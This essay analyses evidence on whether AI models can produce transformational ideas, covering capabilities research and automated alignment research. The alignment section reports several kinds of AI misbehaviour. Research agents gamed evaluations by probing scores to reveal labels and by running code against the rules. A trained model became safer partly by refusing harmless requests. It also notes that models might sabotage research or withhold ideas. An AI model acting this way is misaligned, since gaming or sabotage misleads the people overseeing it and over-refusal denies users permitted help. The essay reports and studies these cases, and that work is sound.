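A model that becomes more reliable at each step can solve problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time. By the pass@256 standard it has gained a new ability, although it could already do every step. Such gains in reliability may partly explain how models solved famous problems in 2026. But if the proof needs a step that the model never takes, a higher success rate on the other 19 won't let it finish.

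Models may need to see some joined steps in earlier training before reinforcement learning can teach them to join more. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports an experiment with chains of small algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Models that had seen two-part chains in earlier training learned longer ones through reinforcement learning, but models that could solve the separate parts and had never seen a chain did not improve at all. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have, so the question is still in dispute. *Composition-RL* (2026) fits either view, since training on pairs of joined problems improved results on groups of three.

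Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used Boden's categories to test what this kind of training teaches. They trained Qwen models on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another. Performance improved notably on harder versions of the training problems, only a little on problems that required joining two skills, and hardly at all on problems that called for a different approach. In one example of the last kind, the training problems asked how many five-letter words a small set of letters can form, which a model can answer by listing cases. The test problems used letter sets of any size, for which it is better to count all possible words and subtract those that break the rules.

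That switch is transformational only relative to the model's habits, because mathematicians have long known both methods. The training also did not encourage the models to switch, since listing cases had always earned the reward. The result is still relevant to research, where developers will usually reward a system for whatever works on present problems. The models are now old, and none of the reinforcement learning studies described here includes a leading model of late 2026. Yang's largest model had 32 billion parameters. Forecasters should therefore trust the direction of the reported effects more than their size.

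### Asking for a change of rules

If training has only given models a habit of recombining, explicit instructions might overcome it. *Universe of Thoughts* tests this by running each of Boden's three kinds of creativity as a separate search:

- The combinational search finds a problem in a distant field, works out what makes its solution succeed, and applies that mechanism to the original problem.
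- The exploratory search starts from a known solution and tries nearby variations, with the rules fixed.
- The transformational search proposes a changed set of rules, keeps the requirements that cannot change, and looks for solutions that the new rules allow.

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, who designed the system, first tried it with GPT-4o on three design tasks: controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge, setting electricity prices to reduce peak demand, and bringing different social groups into contact. Ten PhD students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the results for novelty and usefulness, and creativity was the average of those two scores. The students' scores gave the transformational search a creativity of 0.68 for the bridge and 0.62 for electricity, compared with 0.65 and 0.56 for the best rival methods using the same model. The differences are small, and each method produced only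 ten answers per task.

They then used the small model Qwen3-14B on 100 tasks that asked for scientific hypotheses, with Google's Gemma-3-12B as the main judge. The exploratory search ranked first of seven methods, winning 32.7% of its comparisons. The combinational search won 19.5%, the transformational search 17.3%, and a single plain prompt 14.3%. With another model, GLM-4-9B, the plain prompt ranked first.

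The judges never decided whether an answer changed the rules of a field, so the scores can't show that the transformational search produced transformational novelty. They do suggest that a model can drop an assumption on request without producing much worse ideas. The model often found a useful change of rules but then failed to work out what followed from it. When Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani made it derive a consequence in some of the failed cases, the average rank rose from last of seven to 2.5. Some improvement was likely anyway, because they had picked cases that went badly. But if the main difficulty is reasoning through the consequences, better reasoning should reduce it, and developers could then change the tendency to recombine fairly easily.

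### Learning from few examples

A new concept begins with very few examples, often a single paper. A model can read that paper and use the concept while it works on a task, but its parameters normally stay the same, so it starts the next task without it. Developers can add the paper to later training data, but one paper has little effect because models learn most things from a great many examples. The training text of Meta's Llama 3 would take a person more than a thousand lifetimes to read, even at 16 hours a day.

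This would favor recombination, because a model is best at handling concepts that thousands of people have already explained, applied and argued about, and no one has done that for a concept the model formed yesterday. A human researcher who spends a year with a new idea gradually learns where it applies and where it fails, and never writes most of that down.

Notes can replace some of this memory. An agent can record its findings and read them before the next task, and a model that can take in more text can use longer notes. Nobody has established whether a model that reads a description of an unfamiliar concept can use it as well as one that has practiced with it. The three rounds in Cai and colleagues' experiment show that a few dozen worked solutions can sometimes change a model's abilities. But the methods in those solutions were probably familiar from mathematics the models had already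 read, so the result is weak evidence of how models would handle concepts that are new to everyone.

### Many small discoveries

One reply is that a transformation consists of many small discoveries, each of which depends on the ones before. If models can make the small discoveries, they only need to absorb each one before looking for the next. Recombination could then lead to new concepts, after a delay that depends on how quickly models absorb what they find.

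Let *n* be the number of steps, *d* the time to make each discovery, and *a* the time to absorb it. The transformation takes *n*(*d* + *a*). Suppose a new concept needs 40 steps and each discovery takes a day. If a model absorbs discoveries only when its developers release a new version, and they do so every four months, reaching the concept takes about 13 years. Making discoveries ten times faster would save only 36 days. If the model could absorb each discovery in a day, reaching the concept would take 80 days. Running more copies of the model wouldn't help much either, because they would all depend on the same update.

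History gives the argument some support. General relativity and the theory of benzene each developed in stages over many years. People describe them as single leaps partly because they forget the stages.

However, the argument depends on each step looking worth keeping when it arrives. Einstein took his first step toward general relativity 12 years before an eclipse confirmed the theory's prediction about starlight. A system that kept only ideas with a confirmed benefit might have discarded that step. Reinforcement learning has an extreme form of this weakness, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Small steps will add up most reliably in fields where someone can check each one separately.

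It also assumes that absorbing one discovery doesn't damage the others. The studies of reinforcement learning give reason to doubt this, because models repeatedly lost some solutions while gaining others. If each update destroyed 2% of what remained from earlier updates, less than half of the first discovery would remain after 40 updates. Developers can reduce this loss by mixing old material into the new training, but that makes each update slower.

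Even with these objections, the argument weakens the idea of a permanent barrier. Opponents of the argument would need to identify a step that is too large for a model to find and that nobody can divide into smaller ones, and they have not done so for any well-studied discovery. But supporters have yet to show a model carrying out a long series of small steps without people choosing which ones to keep.

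### What each cause predicts

The four causes lead to different expectations about future models. In the table, "continual learning" means that a model keeps updating its parameters as it works.

| Cause | Larger models and more data | Longer search | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting likely text | Models copy less and vary their ideas more | Ideas improve if the model can plan in writing | Little change unless the objective changes |
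| Reward for checkable answers | New abilities come mostly from better base models | Reliable methods go further, but unusual ones stay rare | Gains in checkable fields, with some loss of older solutions |
| Weak learning from few examples | Slow improvement, mostly on well-documented concepts | Little lasting effect | A large gain only if a few examples are enough for an update |
| No lasting memory | Almost no change | New ideas help with one task and then disappear | New ideas build on one another across tasks |

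Existing evidence on model size and search fits the view that models favor synthesis because it is rewarded better than the view that they favor it because it is likely text. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of research ideas, longer reasoning made models favor synthesis even more, and the larger models in each family were no closer to people than the smaller ones. Both findings come from single prompts, though, and a different reward could change them.

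To test whether memory is the main limit, researchers could give two copies of a model the same unfamiliar theory and a month of problems to solve with it. One copy would update its parameters as it worked, and the other would only keep notes. If the updated copy did much better on new problems that need the theory, lasting memory would be a large part of what models lack. If both did equally badly, forecasters would have more reason to suspect a deeper weakness in how models form and use concepts.

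A forecaster who thinks reward is the main cause can expect fairly gradual change, as developers find better ways to encourage unusual solutions. Continual learning could arrive suddenly, and extrapolating from models that lack it would not predict it. Assigning it a separate probability for each year is better than averaging it into a smooth trend.

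## Estimating how much conceptual change AI capabilities research needs

AI researchers can measure many of their improvements by how much computing power each one saves, so capabilities research has a more detailed historical record than patents or drugs could provide. A forecaster can list the main improvements, classify each by its kind of novelty, and calculate what share of the field's gains came from the transformational ones. The forecaster must then convert this figure into the transformational share, which is a share of research time.

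The usual measure of an improvement in training methods is the compute-equivalent gain. A new method has a gain of 2× if it matches the old method's performance with half the computing power. Gains multiply, so each idea's share of the total is calculated with logarithms. If one idea gives 10× and another gives 1,000×, the total is 10,000×, and the first idea accounts for log 10/log 10,000, or a quarter of it.

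### Two estimates for the transformer

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of roughly 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. They attributed a factor of 7.2 to the transformer, about 20% of the total on a log scale. The 95% interval for that factor was 3.3 to 45.7, or 12% to 38% of the total.

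Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments instead. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more or less compute each version needed to reach the same score. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than 2×, and all the changes together reduced it by less than 10×. When the team added other researchers' estimates for improvements it had not tested, the total was still under 100×, far below 22,000×.

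They attribute most of the gap to improvements whose benefits grow with scale. Before the transformer, many strong language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Both designs make fewer errors as compute *C* increases, but the transformer improves faster. In the fitted curves, the part of the error that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs and *C*^−0.093 for transformers. Halving it takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as developers train larger models, even if nobody improves the design.

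Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360×:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| New rule for dividing compute between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised that a developer with 100 times more compute should train a model about 29 times larger on only about 3.5 times more text. Researchers at DeepMind corrected this advice in 2022, finding that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about ten times each.

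Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* why the two estimates for the transformer differ so much. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs had grown tenfold by 2025, the method of Ho and colleagues would have recorded a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though developers had adopted no new algorithms after the switch.

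The 72% figure is also uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360× to 485× in one direction and to 35,860× in the other, although the transformer and the new rule still account for most of the total.

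Gundlach and colleagues may also underestimate the gain from mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each word. They count it as a constant 2×, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that put it at 7× or even 20× in larger training runs. A gain of 7× would reduce the transformer's share of the total to about 63%.

### What kind of novelty the transformer was

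The estimate depends mainly on how a judge classifies the transformer, because it accounts for so much of the total. The fairest comparison is with what machine-learning researchers knew at the start of 2017, a few months before the transformer paper appeared.

The transformer's main components already existed. In 2014, machine translation researchers introduced attention, which lets a network weigh how relevant each word is to another. In 2015, image recognition researchers introduced residual connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged and make deep networks easier to train. Convolutional networks could process all the words of a sentence in parallel during training. A specialist could have described the transformer in existing terms, as a translation network that keeps attention but no longer reads the words one after another.

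By the four questions, the transformer was combinatorial. The best candidate for a rule that it broke, reading words in order, looks more like a habit, because convolutional models had already done without it. Experts had to learn a few new terms, such as "multi-head attention", and many were using the design within about a year.

The best argument for calling the transformer transformational depends on what researchers later did with it. By 2020 they had found that a large transformer could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which changed their idea of what a language model was for. However, they found this by making the model much larger, so it is better to classify this finding as a separate discovery.

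The other large gains are easier to classify. The 2022 rule for dividing compute was exploratory, because it corrected a measurement researchers already knew how to make. Mixture of experts goes back to 1991. The share of the gains from transformational work is therefore 72% if the transformer counts as transformational and zero if it does not.

Even if the transformer was combinatorial, zero is probably too low an estimate for the share of important results that were transformational. Gundlach and colleagues count only about eight improvements. If 13% of important results in the field were transformational, a sample of eight would contain no transformational results about a third of the time.

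### The choice of period

The estimate depends almost as much on the starting date as on whether the transformer counts as transformational. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) covers 2019 to 2025, when the leading public designs were all transformers. Patel and Han paired each year's public model designs and training methods with each year's public datasets, trained small models on every pairing, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better designs and methods produced a 3.7× gain, while better data produced a 12.0× gain. The data improvements were mostly larger collections of web pages and better ways to filter them, which are exploratory. The transformational share of the measured gains for this period is therefore close to zero either way.

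These results come from small models, and Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large ones. They also point out that many changes to model design made very large training runs possible without making small ones more efficient. An efficiency measure captures little of this benefit.

The measured gains also leave out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason before answering was equivalent to using about 10 times as much compute. That move was also combinatorial, because it combined two existing techniques, reinforcement learning and written reasoning.

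### Converting gains into research time

An idea that produced 72% of the gains may have taken far less than 72% of the work. Let *g* be the transformational share of the gains, measured in logarithms, and let *r* be the gain from an hour of transformational work divided by the gain from an hour of ordinary work. The transformational share of research time is then (*g*/*r*)/(*g*/*r* + 1 − *g*).

| Assumption about the transformer | Share of gains | Share of time if *r* = 1 | Share of time if *r* = 10 |
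|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformational, with the gain that Ho and colleagues estimate | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Transformational, with the gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate | 72% | 72% | 20% |

Nobody has measured *r*. The hours have to include failed attempts to replace the LSTM, which are much harder to count than the work of the transformer's eight inventors. Still, *r* = 1 is implausible in the last row, because it would mean that researchers spent 72% of their time from 2012 to 2023 looking for a replacement for the LSTM. But most of them spent the second half of that period working on transformers.

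### AI's contribution so far

Company reports suggest that AI is speeding up the ordinary part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks both multiples overstate the true gain. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though its computing power had also grown.

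Measured speed-ups have grown quickly. In 2025 Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. In a standard Anthropic test, a model rewrites the code that trains a small AI system to make that code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* reports almost 70× for the later Mythos 5.

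A leading company could not expect to make its main training runs 52 times faster in this way, because its engineers have already optimized that code. Byrnes also points out that this kind of optimization is limited because a chip can't exceed 100% of its capacity. All these results are also exploratory, because people had fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance.

Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research taste. The company found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A judging model that was shown how each session ended rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these results don't show that the models choose better than researchers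 in general. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is evidence of better judgment, but choosing the next step in a debugging session rarely requires a new concept.

### The case for a new paradigm

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. His main reason was that models generalize much worse than people. Yann LeCun left Meta around the same time to found a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. He considers language models a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. Both men took these positions before the mathematical results of 2026, but those results don't directly test how well a model learns something unfamiliar from a few examples.

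Byrnes makes the most quantitative case. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate leaves out better data, longer inputs and reinforcement learning, so overall progress could still be fast. He thinks the small gain supports the view that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows. He expects a paradigm that depends much less on training data to replace language models eventually, but admits that he has no experience of training language models.

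Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, draws a similar conclusion from companies' spending. They were paying for exercises that teach models one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this approach would be doomed if a system that learned as people do were close.

### The case for many small improvements

Like Clark, Anthropic replies that most progress is incremental. A stronger version of this reply is that enough small improvements could together match a new paradigm. If each improvement gave a 1.2× gain and the gains multiplied fully, about 32 of them would match the transformer's 352×. Automated researchers that ran thousands of experiments might find that many fairly quickly.

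But improvements usually overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from each change between an LSTM and a modern transformer and expected a 21.7× gain, but measured only 7.9× when they combined the changes. On a log scale, the combined gain was about a third smaller than expected. With that much overlap, matching the transformer would take 48 improvements. The changes made after 2017 overlapped more. Forethought cites figures from an earlier version of the same study, in which those changes should have given 3.5× but gave only 1.3×. With that much overlap, matching the transformer would take about 150 improvements.

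Data may be a better source of small improvements. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. Better data has also contributed more than better designs in recent years, at least for small models.

Some ideas yield larger gains at larger scale. Forethought argues that more compute makes these ideas easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100×, and its discoverer would need little taste to see its value. Capabilities research would therefore need less insight as computing power grows. However, Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea can look useless in a small experiment and prove valuable in a large one. Automated researchers who screened ideas with thousands of small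 experiments could discard an idea as valuable as the transformer.

Progress could also stall for reasons unrelated to concepts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the available training compute. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that real-world practice will be scarce. He writes that because no record exists of how people close a funding round or negotiate with a militia, a model in a data center cannot learn to do these things well, however good its algorithms are. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such shortages would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. A forecaster who expects delays from compute or data should enter them separately, without changing the transformational share.

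### An observation that would separate the two cases

The two cases imply different rates of progress at a fixed amount of compute. Patel and Han found that better designs and methods gave gains of about 1.24× a year between 2019 and 2025, when people did nearly all the research. Researchers could repeat the comparison in two years, starting from the best public design of late 2026. At the old rate, the gain would be about 1.5×. If AI had made this research three times as productive, two years would bring six years of gains, or about 3.6×.

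Researchers would have to remove the changes one at a time, as Gundlach and colleagues did, as well as measure the total gain, because one new idea could produce all of it. A large gain spread over dozens of changes would support the case for small improvements. The case for a new paradigm would be supported if the rate stayed near 1.24× despite several times more experiments, or if a large gain came almost entirely from one unfamiliar design.

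The comparison should use large models, since small ones would miss gains that grow with scale. It should also start from a current design, because the measured gain depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of future models could appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. The biggest obstacle is that the leading companies don't publish their methods, so outsiders can test only public ones.

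### A range for the transformational share

For capabilities research that continues along present lines, a reasonable range for the transformational share is 1% to 20%, with a best guess of 5%. The lower end assumes that the transformer was combinatorial and allows for the small number of improvements anyone has measured. The upper end assumes that the transformer was transformational, that it produced 72% of the gains, and that transformational work yields ten times as much per hour as ordinary work.

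The range is wide mainly because the estimate can move from almost nothing to a fifth depending on how one disputed invention is classified, and because nobody has counted the hours researchers spent on failed ideas. If Sutskever, LeCun and Byrnes are right that automated research needs a new paradigm, the record since 2012 is a poor guide and the share could exceed half. As with continual learning, a forecaster should give that possibility its own probability.

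## Estimating how much conceptual change alignment research needs

Alignment researchers have no measure of progress comparable to computing power saved, because nobody can say how much closer a result has brought them to aligned AI systems. A forecaster therefore has to divide alignment research into parts and judge each one separately:

- *Measurable post-training work* means training an already capable model further so that a known failure, such as deception, becomes rarer on a benchmark.
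- *Interpretability* is the study of how the numbers inside a model produce its behavior.
- *Evaluation design* means building tests that reveal failures, including ones that nobody has measured before.
- *Conceptual work* asks what researchers should measure at all. One such question is what it would mean for a system much smarter than people to be aligned.

The best evidence on automation concerns measurable post-training work, on which Anthropic published two studies in 2026.

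### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model, the teacher, labels examples and makes many mistakes. A larger model, the student, has to learn from those labels. In the main task, each label recorded which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

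PGR = (student's score − teacher's score)/(student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing hypotheses, writing code, training models, and posting their findings to a shared forum. They reached 0.97, and Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000. The agents improved faster when each started from a different, loosely worded research direction. Without those directions, they soon converged on a few approaches.

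The 0.97 probably overstates what the agents achieved. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test data. Some also cheated in ways that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. One trick was to change a single answer and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. In a programming task, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked, though they were supposed to learn from the teacher's labels.

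The methods also transferred unevenly. The best one worked on mathematics and programming tasks as well, but another failed on programming. When the team tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they implemented it badly.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) moved from this stand-in problem to ten failures that models actually show, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

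Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the others' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before testing it. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result.

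For each benchmark, the program calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks, so even gains scored higher than lopsided ones. Closing half the gap on two benchmarks gives 0.5, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives 0.3. A method that failed to improve on any one of the benchmarks scored zero.

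For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another. Some gains were modest, though. The best method for sycophancy closed only 26% of the distance on the benchmarks it was designed to improve.

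Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose training methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from about 150 scored attempts.

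That difference could explain the whole result. Humans contributed 30 ideas, or about four for each failure. If the two groups' ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of the 154 ideas for a given failure would come from an agent 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven failures about 82% of the time. The comparison is therefore good evidence that it helps to make many low-effort attempts and score them quickly, but weak evidence that the agents' individual ideas were better.

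Human ideas did not help the agents much either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's proposal did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In another test, five agents, each given a different human idea, explored more widely at first, but within about 20 methods they had converged as much as the other teams.

### What kind of novelty the methods show

Judged against the machine-learning literature at the start of 2026, none of the winning methods that the two teams describe in detail is transformational.

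| Method | How it works | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher, PGR of 0.93 | Finds a pattern inside the student that tracks truth, trusts labels that agree with it, then makes random changes to the student and favors those that make its answers more consistent | Combinatorial |
| Weak teacher, PGR of 0.75 | Keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the student's own way of grouping them | Combinatorial |
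| Sycophancy | Pushes a model's internal activity away from sycophancy, then trains the model to imitate this altered version of itself | Combinatorial |
| Deception | Trains a model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted claim is true | Exploratory |

Every component of the methods was already in the literature, and a specialist could have described each method in existing terms. The second method, which Wen and colleagues call "alien", is made of standard statistics. The researchers also spent far less time understanding the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them, so experts don't seem to have needed new concepts to understand them.

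The best human idea for deception used the same central mechanism as the agents' method. This suggests that people also make progress on such failures mainly by recombining and refining known techniques.

Chen and colleagues tried to push the agents further from the literature by approving a method only if a judging model rated it surprising enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy, where the human ideas averaged 36, and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, where they averaged 41. In the audits, the more novel method was much safer than the usual one for power seeking, but barely better than no training for sycophancy. The ratings measure distance from published work, not whether a method changes the rules. Still, the increase suggests that agents stay close to the literature partly by default.

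### What the benchmarks missed

The agents' failures show how much depended on the people who chose the measures. One team of agents worked with a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 2% on another, and on a third it did worse than no training.

In a week-long run on a larger model, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure at once. The highest-scoring submission reached 48, but it had become safer partly by refusing more harmless requests. The team caught this because they had expected it and added a test for it. The best submission they accepted scored 22.

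Higher benchmark scores did not always mean safer behavior, either. In the Petri audits for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, the top-ranked method scored 5.7, and a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures and do not settle on an explanation. The later improvements may have been specific to the benchmarks.

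Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Some evaluation design is ordinary, such as adding a check for refusals. The dispute about alignment is over how much of the rest requires concepts that nobody has.

### The case that the central concepts are missing

John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI would be in the same position. They couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one, and trial and error wouldn't help because they wouldn't notice their failures.

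In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Abram Demski suggests that the bad answers would be persuasive because language models tend to be convincing rather than correct when the two conflict. He also writes that researchers lack a good formal model of what it would mean to solve the hardest parts of AI safety. His example is the pointers problem, which is roughly how to make a system's goals refer to the things people value when those things are part of people's own picture of the world.

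Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on alignment theory, is more pessimistic. In a comment on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), Benson-Tilsen estimates that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to a solution, and doubts that anyone can even direct newcomers to the parts that matter. Another commenter gives an example of a problem that nobody has managed to define. Some theories of decision-making need "counterlogicals", which describe what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. Counterlogicals don't exist, so mathematicians can't derive their properties in the usual way, and someone has to decide by philosophical argument which properties they should have.

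If these writers are right, an agent that recombined ideas from across the alignment literature would produce work that looked sound but missed the problem, and more attempts would produce more of the same.

Part of Demski's evidence is out of date. He described how early 2025 models wrote plausible but false proofs, and models have since proved famous conjectures. However, they did so in a field with proof checkers, which cannot establish that a definition of alignment is correct.

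The history of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis also gives some reason for doubt, since specialists expected its proof to need new concepts and it didn't. But this precedent is weaker than it looks, because number theorists agreed on what they were trying to prove, while the claim about alignment is that researchers don't yet have a statement to prove. Benson-Tilsen's estimate is also a personal judgment, described in the comment as very rough.

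A reviewer of Wentworth's essay objects that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it. If it weren't, even a person who solved alignment could never convince anyone else. This is a good reply to the claim that people couldn't recognize any good ideas, but it doesn't settle whether they could recognize enough of them.

### Aligning one successor at a time

The most direct answer to the missing-concepts view is that people don't have to start by aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith proposes aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. Such systems could then do much of the remaining research, including any conceptual work it requires.

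He is cautiously optimistic that reaching this first goal won't require a major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. He expects it to require a lot of the empirical work that researchers already do.

Critics reply that a superintelligence would be like a rocket, which engineers must understand extremely well because of the forces involved. Carlsmith agrees that deep understanding will be necessary, but he asks how much of what people learned about rockets and nuclear reactors came from ideas that neither experiments nor mathematics could check. He adds that humans need not have this understanding themselves if AI systems do the later work.

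Chen and colleagues tested one such step. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score in the Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This was exploratory novelty, because Sonnet 5 could change only the data.

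The result supports the step-by-step view, but the step was small. The two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The researchers also judged success with the audit that Sonnet 5 had been optimizing, so a flaw that the audit couldn't detect would have gone unnoticed. Such flaws could matter over many steps. If each step had a 3% chance of leaving a serious flaw that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such flaw in 20 steps would be 46%.

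In the comments on Demski's essay, one critic argues that an AI system that writes plausible nonsense about alignment should also write it about improving itself, and so could not build anything dangerous. Demski answers that developers can quickly test whether an improvement works now, but not what it will lead to later. They would therefore catch bad ideas with immediate effects but miss those with delayed effects.

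The disagreement is about whether tests will reveal each new kind of failure while people can still correct it. If so, researchers can proceed much as they do now. If some failures appear only in systems too capable to correct, researchers would have to predict them, and a missing concept would do the most harm there.

### Producing an idea and recognizing that it is right

Carlsmith's essay also helps to separate the risk that a system can't produce the idea a field needs from the risk that people can't tell the idea is right. Writers on alignment often treat these two obstacles as one.

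His division between checkable and conceptual research concerns whether people can recognize a good idea. Checkable work includes "number-go-up" tasks, where people only check whether a measurement improved, and "normal science", where they also have to interpret the results. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue. He thinks philosophy has a much weaker record of reaching agreement than the sciences.

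Conceptual research in this sense is different from research that needs transformational novelty. Relativity was transformational, but Carlsmith notes that it falls outside his category because astronomers could test it. A safety case, an argument that a particular system is safe to use, may need only familiar concepts and still be very hard to judge. The table gives examples of all four combinations.

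| | Experiments or proofs can check it | People can only argue about it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing concepts are enough | A training method that makes deception rarer | A safety case that combines many kinds of evidence |
| A new concept is necessary | A theory that predicts which goals a model will acquire in training | An account of what it means for a system's goals to match what people value |

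If models did show transformational novelty, they could make progress on everything in the left-hand column. The right-hand column would still be difficult because right proposals there are hard to recognize. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are right, and reviewers accept 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The reviewers will accept eight right proposals and 198 wrong ones. If the model becomes ten times as likely to be right, they will accept 80 right proposals and 180 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds of what they accept will still be wrong.

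People can also judge the process that produced an idea. A researcher usually has good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to find the truth, but less reason to believe this about a model that learned to please its evaluators. The problem would be worse if a model were deliberately sabotaging the work or withholding good ideas.

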